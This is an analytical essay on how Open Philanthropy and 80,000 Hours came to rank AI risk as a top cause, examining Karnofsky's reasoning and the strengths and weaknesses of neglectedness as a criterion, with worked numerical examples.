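The staff were less sure that early work would help. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. By then, other people might understand the problem better and do the important work, making anything done in 2015 redundant or inefficient. But many researchers in one survey had given a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. A mature research field might also take many years to build, so starting only once the danger was obvious could be too late. And some of the research would be useful for nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if it had no effect on the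 distant ones.

### "Highly neglected" in May 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI would get more of Open Philanthropy's senior staff time that year than any other cause. He rated its importance as extremely high, its neglectedness as high and its tractability as reasonable.

Musk was now putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor of similar size who focused on the risks. Open Philanthropy had also hired Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had helped run the grant competition, to survey the whole field. Karnofsky concluded that far less work was being done than could be productive. Few leading AI researchers studied the risks, partly because their profession gave them little incentive to. He also wanted more institutions with policy expertise to consider how governments and companies should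 respond to advanced AI.

This conclusion depended on whether OpenAI's own efforts to reduce the risks counted as part of the field. If they did, Musk had not left it. OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion, and if only 1% of that went to safety research, it would match Musk's entire gift of the year before. Karnofsky called the case for neglectedness "fairly strong" but open to doubt, because well-funded AI laboratories had said they wanted to reduce the risks and might end up doing all the necessary work.

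Karnofsky's forecast had changed too. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

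Published evidence played a small part in the estimate. The survey that Karnofsky considered most useful asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He gave the survey limited weight because the respondents had probably answered off the cuff. He relied more on long technical discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, young AI researchers who were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned that they were not a representative sample. Most of these conversations were undocumented, so outsiders could not check them.

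The forecast raised AI's rating for importance. Karnofsky thought the stakes were so much higher than in any US policy cause that they outweighed a 90% chance that the work would not matter within 20 years. Without the forecast, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a less prominent one.

The forecast also strengthened the case for tractability, which Karnofsky said had long been his "biggest reservation" about the cause. He had given a lot of weight to the argument that advanced AI would be built on methods so different from current ones that early safety research would be irrelevant. That argument is much weaker if the technology might arrive in 20 years.

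The third change was that Karnofsky had learned of technical problems that researchers could work on immediately. One was how to build a system that learns what people value by watching them. Another was how to make a system detect when its surroundings differ greatly from anything in its training data. In June, he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a newly published paper on such problems. Solving them might reduce the danger directly. Even if it didn't, the work would train people who could be useful later, and Karnofsky thought philanthropy was good at patiently building up a field.

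He still saw few projects that were ready for a grant, and thought it would be easy to do harm. For example, publicity about the dangers could turn AI researchers against the subject or lead governments to regulate AI too early. He wrote that there were "real questions" about whether there was work worth doing yet. But he considered the problem so important and neglected that some chance of useful work was enough for him.

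By September, Open Philanthropy had given $5.5 million to help launch a center led by Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. That was more than four times its contribution to the 2015 competition. In its 2017 review of the earlier grant, Open Philanthropy noted that Dewey had become its program officer for AI risk.

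### Did the criteria decide the matter?

Open Philanthropy might have chosen to work on AI because of the ratings, or the ratings might have made a view that Karnofsky already held look respectable. There is evidence for both.

The delay in 2015 is good evidence that the criteria had some influence. Open Philanthropy kept AI in the second tier and made it a top priority only after checking whether Elon Musk's large gift had left good proposals unfunded. Karnofsky was already convinced that the risk was real, and the gift had made the cause more respectable. If he had only wanted a justification for funding it, he would have had no need to worry about crowdedness.

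The criteria also ruled out causes that had some merit. Antibiotic resistance offered relatively strong opportunities, but the staff gave it the lowest priority because they didn't think it threatened civilization. Atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) was a speculative technology like advanced AI, and the staff rated its risk as medium. They did not pursue this cause because they had heard no strong ideas for reducing the risk.

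But the criteria left a lot of room for judgment. In June 2014, Berger and Karnofsky worked in the same organization, used the same three criteria and had access to much the same evidence, yet they disagreed about AI "to a fairly substantial degree". Karnofsky's view prevailed. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he called his change from skeptic to advocate a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on the cause.

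Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, well before the ratings, from people who later joined the effective altruism movement. GiveWell's staff began talking to MIRI in 2011, partly because many of GiveWell's readers were interested in it. Karnofsky was unconvinced, mainly because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments. He assumed that the experts had good counterarguments and hadn't bothered to publish them. His best guess was that they expected AI to be a tool, which gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, rather than an agent that pursues its own goals. He published a long critique of MIRI along these lines in 2012.

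In 2013, Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule the book, but it got a great deal of favorable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a real problem. None of the critics used the argument about tools and agents. Karnofsky called the book's reception his most dramatic reason for changing his mind, and the Puerto Rico conference another major one. The silence of experts had worried him, but he decided that no established field had the relevant expertise.

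The field was nearly empty before and after this change. In 2012, Karnofsky took the lack of interest as a sign that the arguments were weak, and by 2015 he took it as a sign that the world had missed something. Counting dollars or researchers could not settle which interpretation was right, so he had to judge by reading and by talking to researchers.

He and his colleagues also seem to have leaned toward AI once they took it seriously. In the 2015 investigation, they considered two explanations for why so many prominent researchers had signed the open letter. If the signers really were worried about losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so, which was also a reason for concern. Each inference is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that the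 signatures could only strengthen the case for concern. A detailed rebuttal from AI researchers could still have weakened it. The staff looked for one and were largely unconvinced by what they found.

Open Philanthropy got much of its information from people who already cared about AI risk. Dewey, who surveyed the field for it, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, who summarized the evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, had run MIRI. Beckstead, who took part in decisions about the 2015 grant, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and shared a house with Karnofsky. That institute and its Cambridge counterpart received £1 million from the competition, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Open Philanthropy disclosed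 many of these connections. Because of them, its ratings were not an independent check on the views of people in effective altruism, though this doesn't make the ratings wrong, since few other people knew the field.

Karnofsky was aware of the danger of an "echo chamber", and before the 2016 announcement Open Philanthropy approached AI researchers it didn't know well, making a particular effort to find skeptics. It asked for 35 conversations and got 25. The staff found fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed to support the plans. However, most had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk.

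Karnofsky also noticed that most of the causes that excited effective altruists, including AI, biosecurity and farm animal welfare, had turned out to be outstanding by Open Philanthropy's criteria. He concluded that the movement was better at spotting good causes than he had thought. But by 2016 Open Philanthropy shared friends, advisers and criteria with the movement, so their agreement is only weak evidence for his conclusion.

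On balance, the criteria mainly affected how Open Philanthropy acted on Karnofsky's belief that AI could be catastrophic, which he had formed for other reasons. Doubts about how crowded the field was held AI back for about a year. Crowdedness is also a large part of why AI overtook nuclear weapons, which staff agreed could do extreme harm. A funder who looked only at the size of the danger would have found it much harder to leave nuclear weapons off the list.

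## What counted as work on AI risk?

AI risk's neglectedness score was based on the $10 million a year spent on people who described their own work as reducing that risk. Other computer scientists were trying to make software reliable and secure, and companies that built AI had their own reasons to keep it under control. If their work also made a catastrophe less likely, AI risk was less neglected than it looked. More people might also start working on it as the danger came closer.

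### A count based on motives

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by AI Impacts, a nonprofit that forecasts progress in machine intelligence, gives a detailed count of spending on AI safety. It shows spending rising from $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.6 million in 2016, with a very rough forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the work. By 2016, more than 50 organizations had programs explicitly devoted to AI safety.

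The count covered projects identified as AI safety by the people running them or by people in the field. It left out anyone who worked on verification (proving that a program behaves correctly), auditing or transparency for other reasons, and people working on near-term AI policy. But it included rationality training, which teaches people to reason better and made up about a tenth of the forecast for 2017.

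Who employed the researchers also mattered. AI Impacts assumed that each researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Someone who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might therefore cost about ten times as much while doing similar work. Several key researchers had recently moved to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so spending probably grew faster than the amount of research.

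The topics themselves did not separate dedicated safety work from ordinary computer science. According to Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals listed four technical areas:

- verification, or proving that a system has the formal properties its designers want
- validity, or making sure that a system with those properties doesn't still do something unwanted
- security against manipulation by outsiders
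- control, or keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running

Computer scientists had studied verification and security for decades without superintelligence in mind. The blogger Peter (2016) wrote in *The AI Safety Landscape* that one of MIRI's talks at that year's effective altruism conference was a bit hard to distinguish from a safety talk by someone with mainstream affiliations.

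This overlap doesn't prove that mainstream research was doing much about catastrophic risk. In Open Philanthropy's May 2016 announcement, Karnofsky wrote that few people at the dedicated organizations had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. AI Impacts left out mainstream work partly because its relevance was much harder to assess.

### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, which is work by people consciously trying to solve a problem, from indirect effort, which comes from people pursuing their own interests or working on something nearby. In its example, very few institutes try to prevent the physical causes of ageing, but biomedical researchers as a whole spend far more money, and some of what they learn helps with that goal. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against ageing probably comes from this indirect effort.

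Indirect effort is hard to measure, so 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness. It then lowers the solvability score to compensate, because doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem if others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

Suppose that donors spend $10 million a year directly on ageing, and that biomedical researchers spend another $9 billion, which is only 1% as effective against ageing per dollar. The researchers' spending is then equivalent to $90 million of direct spending, which brings the effective total to $100 million. If doubling this total would solve 10% of the problem, doubling only the direct spending would raise the total by a tenth and solve a little over 1%.

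| How the scorer counts | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All useful effort ($100 million) | 14 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Direct effort only ($10 million), with the correction | 14 | 8 | 4 | 26 |
| Direct effort only ($10 million), without the correction | 14 | 8 | 6 | 28 |

The two consistent methods agree. Someone who counts only the direct effort but still expects a doubling to solve 10% of the problem gets two extra points and overstates the value of a donation tenfold. The opposite mistake is to count all $9 billion in full, which gives the return on an average biomedical dollar. That dollar does far less against ageing than one aimed at it.

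Wiblin based AI risk's neglectedness score on direct spending, but the profile doesn't specify whether the 1% behind its solvability score already allowed for mainstream research. If it did, the total of 27 stands. But suppose, for illustration, that mainstream research was worth as much as another $90 million of dedicated work, and that the 1% was what doubling all of this work would achieve. Doubling only the dedicated part would then remove about 0.14% of the risk, and AI would lose nearly two points. Someone scoring the cause doesn't need to know the true value of mainstream research, but does need to consider it when guessing the solvability.

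A difference of two points wouldn't have put AI behind global health, but it matters in closer comparisons. AI's lead over pandemics was at most four points, and it came from comparing different kinds of figures. The $1 billion for pandemics was an adjusted total that partly counted poorly directed spending, while the $10 million for AI covered only dedicated work.

### Narrow problems and broad ones

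80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it, because carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. For example, improving health in Kenya looks more pressing than improving health in Costa Rica, and either could look very different from improving health everywhere.

If a broad problem receives $100 million and has ten equally important parts, one of which gets only $1 million, that part has a tenth of the scale and a hundredth of the money. If it is equally tractable, an extra dollar does ten times as much good there as the score for the whole problem suggests. Finding such a part helps donors decide where to give, but comparing the best part of one problem with the whole of another is misleading.

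AI risk was a narrow part of a larger effort to make AI work properly. A broader cause called "reliable and secure AI" would have had a much larger budget but scored hardly any higher on scale, since the risk of extinction already accounted for most of that score. It would therefore have looked more crowded and less pressing. The narrow definition was still reasonable for a donor, because a grant could go to groups dedicated to AI risk rather than to average computer science.

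Surveys of AI researchers have defined safety research differently. In a 2016 survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues contrasted work on AI's capabilities with work on minimizing its risks, and 47% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. A later survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), described safety more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and 68% wanted it to have more priority. The researchers warned that the different definitions might explain the increase.

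The definition has since widened further. *Expert Survey* (2025) covers 105 areas of technical research under the heading of AI reliability and security. In 2017, researchers in some of those areas would have counted as working on AI risk only if reducing that risk was their stated purpose.

### This year's money or all of it?

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual spending. That makes sense for something people have to keep providing, such as bed nets. Nets wear out, so the value of another one depends mainly on how many are in use now, not on how much donors have spent since the 1990s.

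Research is different because its results accumulate. A good proof from 2014 is still useful ten years later, so diminishing returns depend on all the work done so far. For AI safety in early 2017, counting all past work made little difference, since the spending that AI Impacts recorded for 2014 to 2016 totals about $12 million, roughly one year's budget at the new rate.

If people need a solution by a certain date, future work matters too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the logarithmic model to all the work done before the deadline, which makes the value of an extra unit of work proportional to:

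1 / (past work + future work before the deadline)

A dollar spent today may pay for an easy discovery. But if later researchers would have made the same discovery anyway, the dollar only frees them to work on something harder, so it is worth only as much as one more dollar added to the total eventually spent.

Suppose spending on AI safety starts at $10 million a year and dangerous AI arrives in 20 years. If spending stays flat, the total will be $200 million. If it grows by 20% a year, the total will be about $1.9 billion, and an extra dollar today will do about a ninth as much good. On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI risk would then score nearly two points lower than a similar cause whose budget stayed flat.

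80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle differences in future effort. It recommends avoiding extreme scores for neglectedness and thinking about where resources are heading. The correction for indirect effort would also work for future effort, since doubling this year's budget solves a smaller share of a problem that will get much more attention later.

There was good reason to expect AI risk to get more attention. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that if transformative AI came very close, many people would be "intensely aware" of the risks and would work to reduce them. When judging importance, he thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely overall, partly because he expected people to take precautions. Anyone who expects those precautions should also expect an extra dollar today to achieve less.

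Developers would do some of the later work to protect themselves. A company loses customers if its product behaves unpredictably, so it has a motive to pay for reliability. It has less motive to prevent a global catastrophe, because it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Karnofsky also worried that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might not take enough care.

This weakens one of the arguments for neglected causes. Donny Feng describes two reasons to favor them, the familiar one of diminishing returns and a second, that a neglected area is unlikely to attract much money later, so nobody will duplicate a donor's work. The second reason may hold for a cause that will stay unpopular, but it was doubtful for AI risk because the danger would attract people if it became visible.

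The expected growth made some kinds of work more neglected than others. Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with preparing for its arrival in the five decades after that, using guesses by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. By their median guesses, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But work on the early case was 1.5 times as well targeted, because people could see more clearly what would be useful, and the late case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so extra work would do about three times as much good if aimed at early arrival. Guesses for how many times more work the late case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the lowest would reverse the result.

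That model assumes that work today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that raising the work done so far by 1% raises all later totals by 1%. The value of extra work then depends on past effort but not on future effort. With the same researchers' guesses, work on late arrival came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

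Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, drew a similar distinction between research and building a field. He thought specific research on a distant risk might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, because it could address the wrong problem or mainstream AI researchers might have done it anyway. But efforts to recruit people or set a better course could be worth ten times as much if they came early. So the prospect of many more people working on the problem later weakened the case for early technical research much more than the case for training those people. Open Philanthropy put a lot of weight on the benefits of building the field.

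### Counting neglect three times

Neglect can raise a cause's rating on all three criteria. A problem that nobody works on stays large, so it looks important, and its easy solutions are still available, so it looks tractable. It also rates highly for neglectedness, so the three high ratings mostly reflect the same advantage. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that informal use of the framework can lead to double counting.

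One remedy is to judge each factor as if all the causes were equally neglected. A donor would ask how bad the danger from AI would be if nobody were working on AI risk or the competing causes, and how quickly AI safety would advance if it had as many researchers as those causes do.

The 2017 profile of AI risk shows traces of the problem. Wiblin expected rapid progress at first "since so few resources have gone into this work", which treats neglect as evidence of solvability. He also wrote that catastrophic accidents were much more likely if too little work went into controlling advanced machines, which connects neglect to scale. AI risk then got 8 points for neglectedness itself.

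The quantified definitions prevent this if people follow them strictly. Scale can rightly be larger when others have done little, because more of the problem remains. But if returns are logarithmic, doubling the effort brings the same progress in an empty field as in a crowded one. Doubling it is cheaper in an empty field, costing $10 million instead of, say, $10 billion, but the neglectedness score already includes that. The easy discoveries are therefore no reason to raise the solvability score. If returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, an empty field should get a lower solvability score than a crowded one.

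But solvability was a guess, and people may not have kept to its definition when guessing. Someone who chose 1% for AI because so few people worked on it, but would have chosen 0.1% for a crowded field, counted neglectedness twice and overstated the return tenfold. Wiblin did not explain how he arrived at 1%, so readers cannot tell whether he did this.

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) points out that multiplying the factors gives expected value under idealized definitions, but that the factors are then no longer rules of thumb, and people probably don't use them this way. Oesterheld thinks that in practice most people call a cause "neglected" to mean either that it has few resources or that they care about it much more than society does. Both are easier to measure than the value of more work, but they matter only as clues to that value.

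### Were there good reasons to stay away?

The case for treating neglect as a sign of impact is strongest when other people have ignored a problem because they don't share the donor's values. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that someone who cares about an outcome K times more than society does should expect work on it to be K times more effective than other work, all else equal.

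If society will pay up to $1 million to save a person alive today but only $10,000 to save a person in the distant future, it will already have funded every project cheaper than those limits. Saving one more person will then cost about $1 million if they are alive today, or about $10,000 if they will live in the distant future. A donor who values both lives equally can therefore do 100 times as much good by helping future people. The same reasoning applies to politicians' attention and academics' time.

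80,000 Hours points out that future people can't vote or buy things, which could explain part of the neglect of AI risk without implying that work on it was useless.

The argument applies only to projects that society is almost willing to fund. 80,000 Hours warns that a project society hasn't seriously considered could be "arbitrarily bad". Most governments and foundations had never considered funding research on superintelligence, so the lack of money from them didn't show that good projects fell just short of their funding threshold.

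The other limit is that K should compare the donor with the cause's existing funders, and in particular with the one who cares least about it. In 2016, the funders of AI safety included Open Philanthropy, which already gave weight to the long-term future, so a donor with similar values had no hundredfold advantage over it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes the related point that neglect is a weak predictor of the value of more work when the other actors share one's values, are well informed and behave fairly rationally.

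AI researchers were better informed than most, and they may have stayed away from work on AI risk because there was little they could usefully do yet. The 2016 survey partly supports this explanation. Respondents were shown Stuart Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and 70% agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Yet 63% thought working on this problem was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

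Still, their answers don't settle the matter. Only 21% of the people invited took part, and a third of respondents had thought little or very little about when human-level machines would arrive. They were also comparing Russell's problem with other problems in AI, and may have judged value by what would advance the field rather than by how much good an extra researcher would do for future generations. And 47% wanted safety research in general to have more priority, while 11% wanted it to have less. The survey's definition of that research included making algorithms easier to understand, so people could support it while thinking that work on superintelligence was premature.

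Wiblin responded to the claim that it was too early to work on AI risk by arguing, as Open Philanthropy had, that human-level AI might arrive soon enough to justify starting. He added that even if the technology was at least 50 years away, a solution might need a series of insights that had to come one after another, so hiring more people later couldn't fully make up for a late start. These replies make early work reasonable, but they don't show that it would be highly productive.

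In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% of respondents considered Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. But they still didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems. If timing had been researchers' main objection, they should have become keener on the problem as AI advanced. More than half now called it harder than other problems in AI, compared with a third in 2016. So their reluctance may have had as much to do with the problem's difficulty, or with the lack of professional reward that Karnofsky had noticed, as with its distance.

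## Does little spending on a problem mean a high return on more?

A small budget is some evidence that more money would do a lot of good, but it is weaker evidence than the 1/R in the formula implies. The inference requires returns to diminish in much the same way across causes, and to diminish from the start, so that the first dollars in an empty field do the most good. Critics have disputed both assumptions.

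### When the better-funded cause is the better one

Suppose a vaccination program and a road safety program could each save 2,000 lives in total. The first $10 million of vaccination saves 1,000 lives, and each further $10 million saves half as many as the last. The first $10 million of road safety saves 100 lives, and each further $10 million saves 5% fewer than the last.

| Already spent | Lives saved by the next $10 million: vaccination | Lives saved by the next $10 million: road safety |
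|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $20 million | 250 | 90 |
| $50 million | 31 | 77 |
| $100 million | 1 | 60 |
| $200 million | Fewer than 1 | 36 |

Both programs have diminishing returns. But if vaccination has received $50 million and road safety $200 million, the next $10 million would save 31 lives through vaccination or 36 through road safety. Road safety is therefore the better choice, even though vaccination is four times as neglected.

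Oesterheld points out that curves of diminishing returns differ in scale as well as shape, and the size of the problem affects the scale. *Against neglectedness*, a forum essay criticizing 80,000 Hours' 2017 article, compares eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, with building a robust system of global governance. There is far more to do on global governance, so its easier tasks should take much longer to run out. *Against neglectedness* adds that problems that many people work on tend to be large, because small ones are solved once several people have worked on them. If so, returns often fall slowly in crowded causes.

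Well-informed funders weaken the link further. In the example, funders who wanted to save as many lives as possible would keep moving money to the better program until an extra dollar did as much good in either. With $50 million in vaccination, that would happen when road safety had about $230 million. A new donor would then do equally well with either, even though road safety had over four times as much money. Real funders are much less careful, so a small budget is still some evidence of a high return.

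An accurate solvability rating would correct for this. Doubling spending on vaccination from $50 million would solve 3% of that problem, while doubling spending on road safety from $200 million would solve 23%, enough to rank road safety first. But anyone who can draw these curves already knows what the next dollar would achieve and doesn't need a neglectedness rating. Others have to guess at solvability, and they tend to guess similar values for different problems, as when Open Philanthropy's staff gave 20 of 24 policy causes the same tractability rating. The ranking then depends on importance and spending. *ITN 201*, a 2025 guide to mistakes in such estimates, advises care with the assumption, defended by Kwa, that tractability differs little between problems. It also recommends defining a problem to include only what people today can predictably affect.

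### How much weight should neglect carry?

Some of the objections in *Against neglectedness* concern the algebra. The percentage increase in resources cancels out of the formula, so the essay considers it irrelevant to the good done. The percentage increase is also undefined for a problem that nobody has worked on, because any contribution would be an infinite increase. A reader replied that people split the formula to get questions that are easier to answer, and that they can switch to absolute amounts when current spending is zero. That reply seems right. The cancellation doesn't make the formula false, though it does mean that convenience is the only reason to include neglectedness.

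The more damaging objection is that neglect is weak evidence compared with even a brief look at the cause itself. The essay accepts neglect as a way to choose what to look into. But 80,000 Hours treated it as equal to scale and solvability, and its profile of climate change listed the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year among the arguments against working on the problem. One reader pointed out that there might be room for $10 billion before returns started to diminish. Nobody can tell from the size of the budget whether that is true, but a few conversations with people in the field might settle it.

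An 80,000 Hours staff member replied in the comments that the organization had thought about many of these issues. The staff member said the issues probably narrowed the gap between AI safety and climate change but didn't reverse their order, and that the organization already believed the gap was narrower than a naive use of the framework implied. This is a substantial concession about the published scores. 80,000 Hours also says that some of its scores imply ten-thousandfold differences between problems, and that it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

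A crowded field may also contain good work that nobody is doing. *Against neglectedness* reports that, in a list of 76 British animal charities, only four appeared to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important near-term problem in that area. Climate activists campaign both for and against nuclear power, so some of their spending cancels out, but the spending on both campaigns still makes climate change look less neglected.

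One reader answered that returns diminish even if everyone else chooses projects at random, because some of the best ones will get funded by chance. That is true, but the effect can be small. If ten out of 100 projects are excellent and other funders pick 50 at random, about five excellent ones will remain. A donor who can recognize them will get the same return as if nobody else had funded anything, until they are all funded.

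The essay's other main objection is that the framework treats workers as interchangeable. A few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, and someone who could do that in one cause might be ordinary in another. 80,000 Hours allows for this by scoring personal fit from 0 to 4 points, which can change a comparison by a factor of 100. For someone choosing a career, fit can therefore matter as much as the difference between a field that receives $10 million a year and one that receives $1 billion.

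Money and people also affect each other. Another reader suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of the product of its money and its number of people. If progress grows with the logarithm of effective resources, the value of another researcher then depends only on how many there already are. Quadrupling the money while the number of people stays the same doubles what one more person adds to effective resources, but it also doubles the total, so each unit is worth half as much. On this model, the value of another AI safety researcher in 2017, when researchers were scarcer than money, was the same as it would have been with less money.

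### Causes that are too neglected

The discussion so far has assumed that returns diminish from the first dollar, but they often increase for a while first. *Concave and convex altruism* (finm, 2022) gives the example of a gold deposit some way underground. Miners first have to dig down to it, then they bring up the easy gold, and finally they go after the gold that is hard to reach. A graph of total gold against effort is therefore shaped like an S. At the bottom of the S, the deposit is completely neglected, but the next hour of digging yields no gold.

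Šimčikas (2020) came across this problem in animal welfare, as described in *A cause can be too neglected*. Almost nobody was working to help fish used as live bait or rodents fed to pet snakes, which at first seemed an advantage. But a new organization would have to gather the basic facts itself, its employees would all be beginners with nobody to learn from, and it would have to persuade donors to care about something they had never heard of. Someone who wanted to fund a suicide hotline could give to an existing one. Šimčikas called this only a minor argument against new causes, and thought donors should judge them by what they could achieve after paying the set-up costs.

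Some of those costs disappear if workers can borrow skills from a neighboring field. A reader suggested that animal advocates could reuse their experience of corporate campaigns. Šimčikas doubted it, because bait companies have no public image to protect, but thought the advocates' experience of lobbying legislators could help. AI safety had more to borrow than work on bait fish did, because machine learning already had trained researchers, university departments and conferences. Still, few people could supervise a student's work on the risks.

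Other causes have a critical mass. A social network is more useful to a new member when it already has many members. A moral view that few people hold may spread slowly until it becomes respectable, then quickly. A bill with 49% of the votes fails, so money spent on winning the last few votes is worth far more than money spent on winning the first few.

Suppose a problem takes $100 million to solve, and spending only $90 million achieves nothing. If donors give $10 million and stop, they have wasted it. A donor who arrives after others have given $90 million can solve the problem with another $10 million, so the tenth $10 million is worth much more than the first. Dividing by past spending would rank the first above the tenth, because the problem looks nine times as neglected after $10 million of spending as after $90 million.

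Whether low spending on a problem means a high return on more depends on whether anyone will finish the work. *Against neglectedness* argues that when most of the value comes at the end, as with a vaccine, every hour of work is equally valuable, because somebody has to do all of it. If donors are certain to keep giving $10 million a year, an extra $10 million brings the solution forward by one year, whether it arrives in the first year or the eighth. If they give $50 million a year, the same gift brings it forward by only about ten weeks. The value of a gift is then inversely proportional to annual spending, as 1/R implies, even though the problem has a threshold. Neglect becomes a bad sign when funding might stop too soon.

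### What if nobody knows the threshold?

People rarely know in advance how much a solution will cost. The table shows the chance that the next $10 million will solve the problem, given that earlier spending has failed, under three beliefs about the cost.

| Belief about the total cost | After $10 million | After $50 million | After $90 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $100 million | 0% | 0% | 100% |
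| Any amount up to $100 million, all equally likely | 11% | 20% | 100% |
| Between $10 million and $10 billion, every doubling equally likely | 10% | 3.4% | 2.2% |

The third belief, the kind of deep ignorance that Cotton-Barratt modeled, gives diminishing returns again. A ninefold increase in spending cuts the chance by a factor of about 4.5, so neglect still suggests a higher return, but less strongly than 1/R would imply. Under the second belief, donors are also uncertain about the cost, but returns increase because each failure means that the solution must be close. Uncertainty about the cost therefore supports the neglectedness criterion only if it spans several factors of ten.

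When a project does have a known threshold, comparing the value of the next dollar can lead donors to reject it at every step. Instead, finm suggests evaluating the whole project by multiplying the value of success by its probability, then dividing by the full cost of getting that chance. If $100 million buys a 50% chance of saving a million QALYs, the project costs $200 per expected QALY, and a donor with $100 million can compare that with other uses of the money. A donor with $50,000 can't do much alone, but might join a fundraising campaign that returns everyone's money if it misses its target.

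### Political reform and collective action

Academic critics have connected increasing returns with the institutional critique, the complaint that effective altruism gives too little attention to changing large institutions. Alexander Dietz blames the movement's focus on what each individual can do. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi examines the game behind Dietz's argument, then changes one number to make a different point. In Broi's game, Alice and Bob each choose between a large reform, which needs both of them, and a small project with diminishing returns. Each entry is the total good done.

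| | Bob funds the reform | Bob funds the small project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the reform | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice funds the small project | 0.6 | 1 |

If both fund the small project, neither has reason to switch alone, because the total would fall from 1 to 0.6, even though it would rise to 2 if both switched. In Dietz's game, the total is 0 when the two choose differently, but they can get stuck on the worse option in the same way. Dietz concluded that altruists need a principle about what they should do as a group.

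Broi doubts that this would help. If Alice and Bob both understand the game and each knows that the other does, they have enough reason to choose the reform without a further principle. If they don't understand it, they won't learn from a principle about cooperating that the reform is worth cooperating on. They can also talk to each other, which effective altruists do constantly.

Broi's own version of the critique is that people habitually assume diminishing returns. A donor who always looks for the best use of the next dollar would never fund the reform, because one person's contribution achieves nothing, and would see no reason to save up for something large. Easy wins might even make the reform harder. If a charity takes over a service that the state runs badly, the people most likely to complain about the state may stop.

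Broi doesn't show that effective altruists have missed any particular reform, and admits that uncontroversial examples are hard to find. Dietz had suggested Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign as an example. But nobody knew how much money would change the result, and the campaign was already well funded, so each additional donor would have expected to raise the chance of winning a little. Broi accepts that uncertainty about the threshold may bring back diminishing expected returns, as in the table of beliefs above. Cotton-Barratt also expected the logarithmic law to apply to lobbying for a range of related policy changes, which have many thresholds, some easier to reach than others.

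The critique matters most when a movement needs one particular reform and knows roughly what it would take. One example might be an international agreement on AI that fails unless every leading country signs it. Spending on it would look wasted until the last country signed, and a small existing budget would not be a reason to spend more.

### The case for the criterion

80,000 Hours acknowledges that some mechanisms produce increasing returns, but thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems, and that increasing returns are more likely within organizations. Returns can diminish across a problem even when each project achieves nothing until it is fully funded. Suppose a problem has ten such projects, each costing $10 million. The best would save 1,000 lives, the next 900, and so on down to 100. If donors fund the best projects first, the first $10 million will save 1,000 lives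 and the last $10 million only 100.

The model applies only to causes with several projects, because it relies on an average across them. A cause with only one or two organizations behaves much more like a single organization. AI safety had only one or two in 2014, but the model fits it better from 2016, when it had more than 50.

Returns also can't increase forever. Someone might find a way to save a few lives for $100 each, but $1 trillion spent at that rate would save 10 billion people, more than are alive. Similarly, a risk of extinction can't fall below zero. Every S-shaped curve must flatten eventually, though a field with $10 million a year may be a long way from that point.

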